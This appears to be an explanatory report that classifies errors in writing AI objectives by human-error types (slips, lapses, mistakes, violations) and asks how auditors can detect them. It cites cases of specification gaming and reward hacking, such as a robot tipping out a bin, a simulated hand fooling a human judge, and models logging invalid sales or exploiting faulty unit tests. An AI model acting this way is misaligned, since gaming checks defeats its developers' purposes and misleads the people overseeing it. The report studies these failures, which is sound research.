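# Errors in Writing AI Objectives: A Classification, and Which Errors Can Be Detected

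## What an AI objective is and how it can be written wrongly

An AI objective is whatever a person writes down to tell an AI system what counts as success. It can be a formula that awards points, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a sentence of plain English. Developers use objectives to train and score systems, and anyone who gives a chatbot a task writes one too. The writer's purpose is the outcome they want. Objectives fail to match their purposes often enough that researchers have been collecting cases for years.

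An error in writing an AI objective can be a slip, such as typing a minus where a plus belonged; a lapse, such as forgetting a condition; a rule-based mistake, such as reusing a formula that worked on an earlier project but does not fit this one; or a knowledge-based mistake, such as having a false idea of what users want. These categories come from researchers in ergonomics and safety science, who put violations, where the person knew better, in a separate class. The distinctions are useful for AI objectives because some errors are plain to anyone who reads the file, while others may be invisible even to the person who made them. The most important observers here are the AI system that works under the objective and an auditor who has the files and logs but cannot question the writer.

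### Reinforcement learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method by which a system learns through trial and error which actions pay. At each step the system, or agent, is in some state, meaning everything relevant about its situation at that moment, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent learns a policy: a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

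$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward received 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor and writes a reward of 1 for each item the robot drops into the bin. There are ten items on the floor, and the robot can bin one per step. If it bins all ten and stops, its return at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 9.6. If it bins all ten, tips the bin out on the eleventh step and repeats this forever, its return is about 91. A good learning algorithm will learn to keep tipping the bin out, because that earns the higher return and nothing in the calculation refers to a clean floor.

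### The forms an objective takes

An AI's objective can be a reward function that a person writes by hand. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, the arm flipped the red one upside down, which raised its bottom face. Even for a task this simple, it is easy to leave out a condition. A fuller description would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

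People can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define it. Developers therefore collect human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Someone still has to write part of the objective by deciding what to ask the raters and what to show them. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human judge think it had grasped the object. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a newer case. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and the habit spread to new models that OpenAI fine-tuned on their outputs.

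For code, the objective is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that each check whether the code returns the expected output for a given input. Programs that check correctness this way are called verifiers. Even a rigorous-looking verifier depends on someone's idea of what a right answer is. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines models that exploit such ideas on reasoning tasks, where the model should find a general rule behind labelled examples. The rule must cover every positive example and no negative one. A list of the positive examples meets that condition without stating a general rule.

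Essays and customer conversations have no such test. Developers can have a language model grade them using a scoring guide, or rubric. The objective is then the rubric together with the grading model's interpretation of it. Sometimes the objective is just an instruction to a model already in use. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put models in the role of a sales agent on the last day of the quarter, with too few valid sales to meet a quota. The models could still meet it by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's.

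The quota is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. So are most of the other measures here. Rogero lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Some tasks can be described directly, without a proxy. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* gives the example of picking out the tiles with a traffic light in them, and chess has a win or a loss. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) points out that for most other tasks, people find it hard to define and measure exactly what they want, so they settle for something easier to measure.

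### From purpose to behaviour

Two more stages lie between the purpose and what the system finally does. The first is the intention, which is what the writer meant to put into the objective, and the second is the objective as written in the file. The robot's owner can make a mistake in forming the intention or in writing the objective.

Suppose the owner never considered that the robot could empty the bin. The owner intended to give a reward of 1 for each item binned, and the code does this with no typing error. The owner made the mistake earlier, in going from purpose to intention, by assuming that the number of items binned measures how clean the floor is.

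A second, more careful owner planned to subtract 1 for every item that leaves the bin. The plan was sound, because with the subtraction the tipping loop is worth only about 4.9, less than the 9.6 for cleaning up and stopping. But the owner forgot to type the line, or typed it with a plus sign, which makes emptying the bin earn points too. In either case, the owner's intention was right but the written objective didn't match it. If the owner forgot the line, the file is identical to the first owner's.

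Kenton and colleagues describe a single gap between the "ideal specification", the task as the designer meant it, and the "design specification", the version that was built. The causes they name include bugs and important details that did not occur to the designer at the outset. Strictly, a detail that never occurred to the designer was not part of the intention either, so that error was made earlier, when the designer formed the intention. This distinction hardly matters for repairing the reward function, but it matters a good deal for detection. A bug departs from a plan that may survive in a comment or design note, where a reviewer can compare it with what was built, but there is no such record of a detail nobody thought of.

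Another way to sort faulty objectives is by their content. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers built nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks, among them traffic control, trained agents on the proxies and then measured how the agents did on the true reward. They reported misalignment in five instances. They sorted the proxies by how each differed from the true reward:

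- Misweighting: the proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, as if the robot's owner put far too little weight on broken vases.
- Incorrect ontology: the proxy captures the concept through a different quantity, such as items binned in place of floor clean.
- Incorrect scope: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, say the kitchen only.

This is useful for describing what is wrong with an objective, but not for explaining how the writer made the error, because each of the three could come from a typing error, a forgotten line or a false belief.

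*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that incompleteness alone does not make an objective unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. The missing subtraction does no harm while the bin has a lid that the robot cannot open, but it can cause harm once the owner replaces the bin with one the robot can open.

The robot can also fail when its objective is written correctly. Its gripper may be worn and drop half of what it lifts, or the robot may have learned something other than what the objective rewards. The same work therefore recommends that investigators check whether a failure came from specification, learning, execution or some mixture of them before they blame the objective.

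### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The bin-tipping is a clear example. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking, although some reserve that term for exploits during reinforcement learning, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note. Their working definition requires that the developers or users did not intend the action and that the action scores highly on the evaluation function.

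Both definitions describe something the system does, but the error is in the objective and can exist without any gaming. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a faulty reward function can seem sound until someone trains a better agent on it. The amount of gaming can also differ between models given the same tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed the tasks more often, by 32% to 170%.

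The researchers had also planted the loopholes. In the coding tasks, one unit test expected a wrong output. In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files was empty, and the model had information that the checking code would look only for an answer in the right format. All the frontier models they tested gamed the tasks at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. This result doesn't measure how often people who write ordinary objectives leave such loopholes by accident.

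Whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the objective. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place this move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score may be satisfied with the flipped block. An observer who sees a strange strategy and a high score, but does not know what the score was for, cannot tell whether the strategy is a brilliant solution or a loophole.

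### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title for cases where a system competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. Suppose the robot's owner has fully repaired the objective, so that it rewards a floor free of litter and deducts heavily for binning anything that is not litter. If the training rooms had only litter on the floor, the robot learns to bin whatever it finds there, including the toys in a house with children.

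*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example from a video game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, but in training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end of the level. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a red "expert" that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a red agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the first agent kept following it despite receiving repeated negative rewards.

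Those negative rewards are a fairly good test for telling gaming from misgeneralisation. When a system games its objective, the objective gives the bad behaviour a high score. Under misgeneralisation, the objective gives the behaviour a low score if anybody applies it to the new situation. The owner should rewrite the reward if the system gamed it, but with misgeneralisation the reward was fine and the training rooms should have included some toys.

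The test is harder to apply when the objective consists of examples or human ratings. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x+y-3, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". This failure can be described as the model learning the wrong goal from correct examples, or as the person who chose the examples leaving out a case. For a language model that answers when it might better have declined, *More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes considering how the labellers would have reacted to a polite refusal during training. If they would have preferred it, the failure is misgeneralisation; otherwise, it is specification gaming. The post predicts that such counterfactuals will become harder to evaluate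 as systems grow more complicated.

Researchers have also moved the boundary over time. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues still counted unforeseen situations after training as a form of misspecification, reasoning that the designer had failed to specify what the system should do in them. Both failures can occur in one system, when an agent generalises badly from an imperfect objective.

### The public list of examples

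In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing collections of specification-gaming examples into one public list and added a form for anyone to submit more. The list started with 30 entries. Krakovna and colleagues put it at around 60 in April 2020, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) at over 70, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) at around 70. Krakovna checks whether each submission fits the definition of specification gaming or is merely surprising. The total therefore counts good, clear examples that people sent in and doesn't measure how common the problem is. As of 2023, most of the clear cases came from toy environments such as the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

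In a copy of an earlier version, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entries have a title, a short description, a link to a video or picture, the authors, the original source and a credit. A later version splits the description into intended goal, behaviour and misspecified goal. Neither version has a column for how the objective came to be written.

One entry concerns a real Roomba. Its owner connected a neural network to the vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba has no bumpers on the back, so it learned to drive backwards. In the entry, the owner describes the reward scheme and the result, but doesn't say whether they forgot about the back or wrongly believed that the sensors went all the way round. Many other entries involve bugs in a physics simulator. In those, the written reward may have been reasonable and the error, if there was one,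 lay in trusting the simulator. The entry on a text generator that produced obscene text is unusual because it includes the developers' explanation that a change to their code had flipped the sign of the reward.

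## Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations: the classification applied to objectives

The Roomba's owner may have forgotten the back of the machine or misjudged where its sensors were, and the reward scheme would look the same either way. Programmers call a problem in the program a fault and the human action that led to it an error, as Panko explains in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). The public lists of specification gaming collect faults. To say anything about the errors behind them, we need a theory of how people go wrong. Psychologists and safety researchers developed the most widely used one between the 1970s and 1990.

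### Norman, Rasmussen and Reason

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of which he had collected himself. For those 200, he accepted only slips that somebody had written down straight afterwards, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking and how they noticed the slip.

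Norman's explanation relies on schemas, organised pieces of know-how that each control part of an action. An intention activates a main schema, which activates smaller ones, and each of these runs when the situation matches its conditions closely enough. A skilled person can therefore act without attending to every step. In his example, a driver means to go to the fish store, and the route there is almost the same as the route home. The driver needs one extra schema to run at the right junction. If it isn't active enough at that moment, the driver goes home instead.

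Norman sorted slips by where in this process they begin. Some begin while the person is forming the intention. In one experimental text editor, for example, a user who typed "edit" without noticing that the editor was in command mode lost the entire manuscript. Others begin when the wrong schema becomes active or the right one fades, so that a habit replaces the intended action or the person skips a step. The rest come from running a schema at the wrong time or not at all. A robot's owner makes the same sort of slip as the driver if they type five bonuses in a row, each with a plus sign, and then type a plus in front of the penalty too.

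Norman deliberately left out errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. The account of these errors draws heavily on the work of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In 1974 Rasmussen and a colleague, Jensen, observed very experienced electricians tracking down faults in equipment. Panko reports that much of the time the electricians used practised skills, such as working a voltmeter. When that wasn't enough, they applied rules they had learned over the years, such as first checking that the device is plugged in. When no rule fitted, they had to reason from their general knowledge of the device and of electronics. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* calls these skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, and describes rule-based behaviour as recognising a situation and applying a stored rule to it.

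James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, combined the two approaches in *Performance levels and error types*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*. Reason argued that a simple division between slips and mistakes was not enough, because the evidence called for at least two kinds of mistake. His scheme, the generic error-modelling system, has skill-based slips and lapses, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution*, he illustrates them with medicines:

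- Slip: a physician writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.
- Lapse: a nurse gives a dose late.
- Rule-based mistake: a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease.
- Knowledge-based mistake: a junior doctor makes no adjustment, because he or she doesn't know that kidney disease calls for one.

The slip and both mistakes could all lead to the same error on the chart, a number that is too high. Rule-based mistakes include misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one, and failing to apply a good one.

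Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, in *Prospective issues for error detection* (2005), match the types to three stages of any action. Mistakes happen in planning, lapses in storage (while the person holds the plan in memory), and slips in execution. For an AI objective, planning means forming the intention, storage means remembering all of it until it is in the file, and execution means writing it down.

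### Omissions and latent errors

People also commonly sort errors into omissions, where a person fails to do something required, and commissions, where the person does it wrongly. Norman thought such labels did not help in understanding the mechanisms. They are still useful for objectives because they describe what a reader can see, either something missing from the file or something wrong in it.

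The term "omission" covers more than lapses. Reason lists four stages at which an omission can start. A person may disregard the need for a step while planning, forget the intention, leave the step out while carrying out the plan, or fail to notice its absence when checking. He says this variety is why omissions are the most frequent type of error. A robot owner who never saw the need to subtract points for tipping out the bin made a mistake, while one who planned to subtract them but forgot had a lapse. Alexander, in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998), initially treated omissions and lapses as equivalent. When she coded pilots' incident reports under each scheme separately, she still found similar numbers of each, with 107 omissions and 101 lapses.

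A memory failure can also make someone write the wrong thing, not just leave something out. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives a misremembered method name as its example of a lapse in source code. Many of the lapses Panko found in one set of spreadsheets were wrong unit costs, which people had read in the instructions and misremembered. For objectives, it is clearer to keep "lapse" for something the writer meant to include but forgot, and to count a misremembered number as a slip, because the writer had a sound intention but wrote something else, as with other slips.

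Reason also distinguished active from latent errors. In Alexander's summary, active errors are made by people who operate a system directly, such as pilots and controllers, and their effects appear almost at once. Latent errors are made by people further away, such as designers and managers, and may have no effect for a long time, until other circumstances trigger them. Panko gives the example of typing a number into a spreadsheet formula instead of a reference to the cell that holds it. The total is correct until somebody changes the cell. In a 1997 experiment, Teo and Tan found that students who did this made more errors later, when they had to change the assumptions.

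Most errors in AI objectives are latent in this sense. The missing subtraction, for example, is latent as long as the robot can't open the bin. A mistyped instruction to a chatbot is an exception, because the user may see the result within seconds. But usually the fault appears when someone else is using the system, after the writer's memory of the work has faded. Alexander assigns the detection of latent errors mainly to software validation and system certification. For AI objectives, reviewers and auditors do the equivalent work.

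### Errors in requirements and spreadsheets

The drivers in Norman's examples and the nurses in Reason's were performing actions, whereas an AI objective is a text that remains after it is written. Researchers have applied the classification to two similar kinds of writing.

Software requirements closely resemble AI objectives because they state what a program must do before anyone builds it. *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* (Anu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research on errors in requirements work and classifies them as slips, lapses and mistakes, with more detailed classes under each. *Human Error Management in Requirements Engineering* (Mahaju, Carver and Bradshaw, 2023) lists typos, missing requirements, missing information and wrong assumptions among the errors in the field, and adds that their effects often surface much later in development.

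Inspectors use the taxonomy to trace a fault back to the human error that caused it, and then look for other faults with the same cause. If a writer misunderstood what the customer means by an "active account", every requirement that mentions active accounts needs to be rechecked. A typing error is much less useful for deciding where to look next.

The taxonomy does seem to help inspectors. In *Effectiveness of Human Error Taxonomy during Requirements Inspection* (2016), Anu, Walia and colleagues compared it with an older taxonomy that had no basis in cognitive psychology. Inspectors using the new one found more faults and found them faster. In *Using a Cognitive Psychology Perspective on Errors to Improve Requirements Quality* (2016), the same researchers compared it with ordinary inspection, where people look for faults without asking about their causes, and again reported results in its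 favour. In a classroom study, *Detection of Requirement Errors and Faults Via a Human Error Taxonomy*, software developers were able to use the categories to classify the sources of faults they had found. These studies are good evidence that the categories help people search, but weaker evidence that people identify the right cause, because a wrong guess about the cause can still lead an inspector to the right paragraph.

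A spreadsheet formula is even more like a hand-written reward function, since both are short calculations meant to capture some quantity. In 1996 Panko and Halverson divided the errors that produce wrong numbers into three classes. Mechanical errors are slips in typing or pointing at cells. Logic errors are wrong formulas, which come from choosing the wrong method or expressing the right one incorrectly. Omissions are things left out of the model. Panko notes that they often result from misinterpreting the situation, which would make them mistakes in Reason's terms.

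Panko and Halverson also separated errors by what happens when someone points them out. Everyone immediately recognizes a "Eureka" error as an error. With a "Cassandra" error, one team member may give a correct warning and the others ignore it. A minus sign where a plus belongs is probably a Eureka error. Using the number of items binned to measure cleanliness could easily be a Cassandra error, because the owner can answer the warning by saying that the robot has been doing fine so far.

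Two researchers tested the classes by independently classifying the errors in the same spreadsheets. They agreed on which 209 errors had produced wrong numbers, and they disagreed about the class of only one error, which three people had made. These three had calculated income by adding expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error and the other a mechanical one, and after discussion they settled on mechanical. The overall agreement is impressive, but the error they disagreed about is also the one most like a reward function with the wrong sign.

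By 2008 Panko had concluded that the class of mechanical errors mixed two different kinds of error, slips and lapses. In a set of spreadsheets by 82 people, 41% of the errors had counted as mechanical. Panko reclassified them as slips (19% of all errors) and lapses (22%). He recommended that spreadsheet researchers distinguish between mistakes, slips and lapses.

### Three questions for the writer

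Reason sorted errors by asking whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved the desired outcome. The table below adapts his questions for someone who has written an AI objective. The adaptation is new to this report, and nobody has tested it the way Anu and colleagues tested their taxonomy.

| Question to the writer | Answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
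| Is this what you meant to write? | No | Slip |
| Did you leave out anything you had meant to include? | Yes | Lapse |
| Did you think it would work? | Yes | Mistake |
| Did you think it would work? | No, and I knew I was cutting a corner | Violation |

Mistakes divide into two kinds, depending on how the writer arrived at the objective. A mistake is rule-based if the writer reused an approach that had worked before, and knowledge-based if they worked the objective out from their own understanding of the task.

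The robot's first owner made a mistake, because they wrote exactly what they meant to write and thought it would work. The mistake was knowledge-based if they had reasoned from a false idea of what the robot could do. The second owner had planned the subtraction, so they made a slip if they typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and had a lapse if they forgot the line.

The wording of the second question matters because almost any owner will agree, once the robot has tipped out the bin, that they left something out. The omission is a lapse rather than a mistake only if they had meant to include it before they saw the failure. People's memories of what they intended are not very reliable, which is a good reason to follow Norman and record the answers as soon as possible.

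Some objectives will fit more than one category. An owner could plan a bad reward and then mistype it, and Norman believed that most slips have several causes anyway. Beginners' errors are also hard to classify, because the classification in *Thinking is Bad* (2008) follows Rasmussen and Jensen, whose scheme was meant for professionals with many well-practised rules. Somebody who copies a reward function from a tutorial has a recipe but not the experience to know when it applies. It seems fair to call their error a rule-based mistake, although it isn't quite what Rasmussen and Jensen saw the electricians do.

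### Violations

In slips, lapses and mistakes, the writer is trying to do the job properly. Alexander quotes Reason, who defines a violation as a "deliberate deviation of actions from safe operating procedures". She adds that people usually commit violations for reasons that seem good to them, often under pressure from their organisation.

Suppose a company requires a second engineer to review every grader before training. An engineer with a deadline skips the review, knowing that the tests don't cover empty inputs. The test file may be identical to one by a colleague who never thought about empty inputs, so an auditor needs other evidence of what the engineer knew. This could be a message to a friend on the team, a comment such as "fix before the real run", or a missing entry in the review log. Such a comment lets the auditor establish a violation with more confidence than is possible for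 most mistakes, but if the engineer told nobody and the company keeps no log, the auditor will probably never detect the violation.

A violation also requires a standard that the writer breaks. For spreadsheets, Panko takes a violation to mean breaking the organisation's policies on how to build them, which assumes that such policies exist. A person writing a prompt at home has no such policy. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect does not make using it a violation, because almost every proxy is imperfect. A writer who documents the weakness and restricts the use of the objective accordingly is following good practice.

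Faults can also be deliberate without being violations. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately put a wrong expected output into a unit test to see what models would do with it. Someone who found that test without the paper might well take it for a typing error. *OntoPret* (2025) uses Reason's categories in a formal vocabulary for interpreting human behaviour, on the grounds that a machine should respond differently to an unintended slip than to a deliberate shortcut. Similarly, when an AI system meets a strange test, the helpful response is to point out the fault if it is a slip. If the writer put it there deliberately, the system needs to know why before it can judge what the writer wants.

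Alexander left violations out of her study because people who deviate deliberately don't need help detecting it. But when the writer of an objective deviates deliberately, everyone else who relies on the objective does need that help. Asking the writer whether they thought the objective would work may not help much, because a writer who expects blame has a good reason to say yes. Panko observes that software testers generally follow the advice to hold developers blameless for errors, while researchers on road accidents treat violations as blameworthy even when nobody crashes.

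### Sorting faults by form

Another option is to ignore causes and classify what is in the file. The division of faulty proxies into misweighting, incorrect ontology and incorrect scope does this. So does a longer list by Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, in *μPRL* (2024), who went through 2,787 items from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the code-sharing site GitHub. In these items developers had discussed problems with reinforcement learning. The researchers identified 48 types of fault, including these in the reward function:

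- The reward function is suboptimal, for example because the developer set poor weights for its components.
- The reward comes too rarely, for example only at the end of an episode.
- The reward function does not cover everything the agent might do.
- The developer failed to rescale the rewards when it was necessary, or rescaled them when it did harm.
- The discount factor is badly chosen.
- The "potential" in a shaping reward is not zero at the final step.

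The last item takes some explaining. Shaping means giving the agent extra rewards as hints, so that it learns more smoothly. One common method assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives a hint worth $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel and the discounted hints add up to

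$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$

If the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so the hints can't change which behaviour gets the most reward. Suppose the robot's owner sets the potential at 3 beside the bin and 0 on the far side of the room, where the robot starts, but forgets to set it to zero at the final step. A robot that ends the episode beside the bin then gets a total of $3\gamma^T$ from the hints, even if it hasn't picked anything up, so it may learn to go and stand there.

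The owner repairs this fault by setting one number to zero, whatever the cause was. But an owner who knew the condition and forgot it had a lapse, which a checklist might have prevented. An owner who copied the formula from a project whose episodes never ended made a rule-based mistake, and needed to know when the formula applies. An owner who believed that hints could never affect the result made a knowledge-based mistake, and a checklist would have helped only if it happened to include this item. A list of the forms that errors take is therefore enough for repairing objectives, but people who want to prevent errors, or to guess what else the same writer got wrong, also need to know the causes.

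Classifying by form is also hard. Two members of the team labelled each item, and before discussion their agreement averaged 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard they cite is to reject data below 0.667. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 0.926. Their list is also likely to understate slips. It omits some categories from an earlier taxonomy, and one reason they give for such omissions is that a fault was a generic coding error. A minus sign typed as a plus would often count as one.

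### One fault, several causes

Critics of cause-based schemes doubt that anyone can apply them to finished work. Powell, Baker and Lawson point out in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008) that a researcher in a laboratory may see someone mistype a formula, but an auditor who finds the formula later may be unable to tell the typo from an error in logic. If a complicated financial formula gives a wrong result, the developer may have specified the problem incorrectly, lacked the necessary knowledge or mistyped something, and Powell and colleagues suspect that sometimes even the developer couldn't work out which. They advise field auditors to classify outcomes rather than causes. Panko has the same doubt about Rasmussen's levels, which came from watching people at work. He asks how anyone could tell rule-based from knowledge-based activity when they have only the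 finished spreadsheet.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the outward form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype. Blavier and colleagues explain that one phenotype can have several genotypes. For example, Alexander's aviation reports included 88 altitude deviations, in which an aircraft was at the wrong height. Of these, 19% came from slips, 48% from lapses and 33% from mistakes. One captain was cleared to descend to 8,000 feet and meant to set that altitude, but entered 3,000. Another intended to level off at 10,000 feet but became distracted by the first officer's actions and kept climbing.

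An investigator who knew only that an altitude deviation had occurred would do best to guess "lapse", and would be wrong in slightly more than half of these cases. For the 79 deviations in heading or course, the best guess would instead be "mistake", since 38% were mistakes, 33% lapses and 29% slips. The public lists of faulty AI objectives don't record causes, so they don't provide the proportions needed for even a rough guess.

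Alexander could classify these cases because the pilots had described what they were trying to do. For an objective, a design note or an earlier draft can sometimes provide that information. Without either, an auditor should often record the fault and leave the type of error open. This limits how widely the classification can be used, but the categories are still meaningful, since the captain who entered 3,000 made a slip whether or not anyone can prove it.

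### The objection from hindsight

Hollnagel and two other safety researchers, David Woods and Sidney Dekker, raise the deeper objection that people apply the label "human error" after they know how things turned out. They argue that using the label can end an investigation before anyone has asked why the action made sense at the time. Woods and colleagues, whom Alexander quotes, define error as performance that is clearly substandard "when viewed in retrospect".

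The objection applies to many AI objectives. A reward of 1 for each item binned looks foolish to anyone who has watched the robot tip out the bin, but the day before it would have looked like a sensible way to get the floor clean. With a locked lid, it might have worked for years. Reason similarly warns against assuming that a disaster must have had an equally dramatic cause. He writes that circumstances largely determine how bad the result is, and that a fatal error may have been an ordinary absent-minded slip.

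But the objection is stronger against some types than others. Whether the owner typed a plus while meaning a minus, or forgot a line, doesn't depend on what the robot did next. These errors depart from the writer's own plan, so a reviewer who has the plan can find them before anyone runs the robot. With a mistake, the plan itself was inadequate, and people often discover this only from the result. Hindsight can therefore mislead people most when they call something a mistake, especially if the writer had no reasonable way to know better.

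Defenders of the classification can also reply that the types help predict how people catch errors. Blavier and colleagues, drawing on work by the psychologist Abigail Sellen, say that people more often notice slips through the action itself and mistakes through the outcome. Someone who makes a slip can notice that they are doing something they didn't intend, but someone who makes a mistake is doing what they intended, so they have no such warning and must wait for a surprising result or for another person to speak up. If that holds for objectives, rereading the file should help a writer find a wrong sign but do little to reveal a false belief about what users want.

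Alexander's results count against a simple version of this reply. She found no significant difference in who detected slips, lapses and mistakes, and air traffic controllers caught most errors of all three types. But pilots had little reason to report slips they corrected within seconds, so most of the errors in her sample were ones that the person who made them had initially missed. Writers have usually missed the errors in objectives that reach training, too. The slips among these errors are the ones that rereading failed to catch, so they may be much harder to find than slips in general.

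## What it takes to notice an error, and how often people do

Someone who rereads a reward function and sees a penalty of 0.5 can't tell that it should be 0.05 unless they remember the right figure or can work it out. Psychologists have found that typists, nurses, students and pilots also need something to check their work against to catch errors.

### Feedback, a reference and a comparison

Alexander writes that, once a person has acted, they need three things to detect an error: feedback about the action or its outcome, a reference such as the result they expected, and a comparison of the two. The robot's owner has all three when they look at the floor in the evening and compare it with their idea of a clean floor. An owner who looks only at the robot's score also has feedback, but the score comes from the reward function, so it will look excellent even while the robot is tipping out the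 bin.

A 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander summarises, shows how these parts can fail. An observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving out medicines, and the nurses noticed none of them. The doctors' original orders were the reference, but the nurses updated patient records from medication cards, and nobody checked the records against the orders again. Some patients' complications also provided feedback, but the staff attributed them to the illness or to a reaction to the drug.

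In software testing, an oracle is a way of knowing whether a result is correct. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the example of a program that creates customer accounts, where the tester can look for the new account. A complex spreadsheet is harder to test because often nobody has done the calculation any other way. The tester could build a separate mathematical model, but people make errors in those too. AI objectives vary in the same way. It is easy to check whether a program won at chess, but a company that wants helpful conversations may have no measure of helpfulness except the grader it is trying to check.

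Sometimes people can't agree on the reference. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of a later book by Reason, quotes Reason's remark that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that "even when detected they can be a matter of debate". Reason says this is because it isn't always obvious what the ideal plan would have been.

According to Blavier and colleagues, Sellen and Norman treat detecting an error, identifying it, and recovering from it as separate steps. An owner who finds litter all over the floor has detected a failure but not yet identified its cause.

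### Noticing the act, the outcome, an obstacle or a warning

Sellen distinguished several ways people discover their errors. One is noticing the act itself, as when a typist knows without looking at the screen that they hit the wrong key, or a person who meant to make coffee realises they are making tea. Blavier and colleagues point out that usually only the person doing it can catch the second kind of slip, because making tea is a sensible thing to do. Similarly, if someone enters a penalty of 0.5 by mistake, a colleague reading the file has no reason to question it if 0.5 is a plausible value.

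People can also notice a mistake from its outcome, which is usually the first sign. To do so, they must have expected something, be able to see the effects, be watching, and connect the surprise with what they did. The last two conditions are hard to meet for someone who writes an objective, since the surprise may come months later and reach another team. Sometimes people look for errors they know they tend to make, such as writing last year's date in January. Someone who has mixed up signs before can check the signs in every new reward function.

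People sometimes notice an error because it blocks what they are trying to do. A person with the wrong key can't open the door, and a programmer who leaves out a bracket may find that the program won't run. But a reward function with the wrong sign usually runs without an error message.

When none of this happens, someone else has to point out the error. Outsiders seem to be better at catching some errors than others. Blavier and colleagues cite work by Woods in 1984, in which operators easily caught their own slips but needed someone with a fresh view to see that they had misdiagnosed a problem. They also cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues, in which observers caught other people's mistakes more easily than their slips. This makes sense because an observer hasn't committed to the plan, so is freer to doubt it, but can't see the intention that a slip departs from.

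In 1990 Sellen asked 75 people to report all the errors they made during the day and how they noticed them. By Alexander's account, they noticed 39.5% of the errors through the outcome, 11.2% through the act and 7.6% because something stopped them, while another person had to step in for 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which people caught when something reminded them or they remembered the intention on their own. Sellen thought this process was fundamentally different and left lapses out of the rest of the analysis. Sellen's later article, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, uses diary records of nearly 600 slips and mistakes. Diaries are good evidence of how people notice errors but not of how often, because people can't record the errors they miss.

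### How often people catch their own errors

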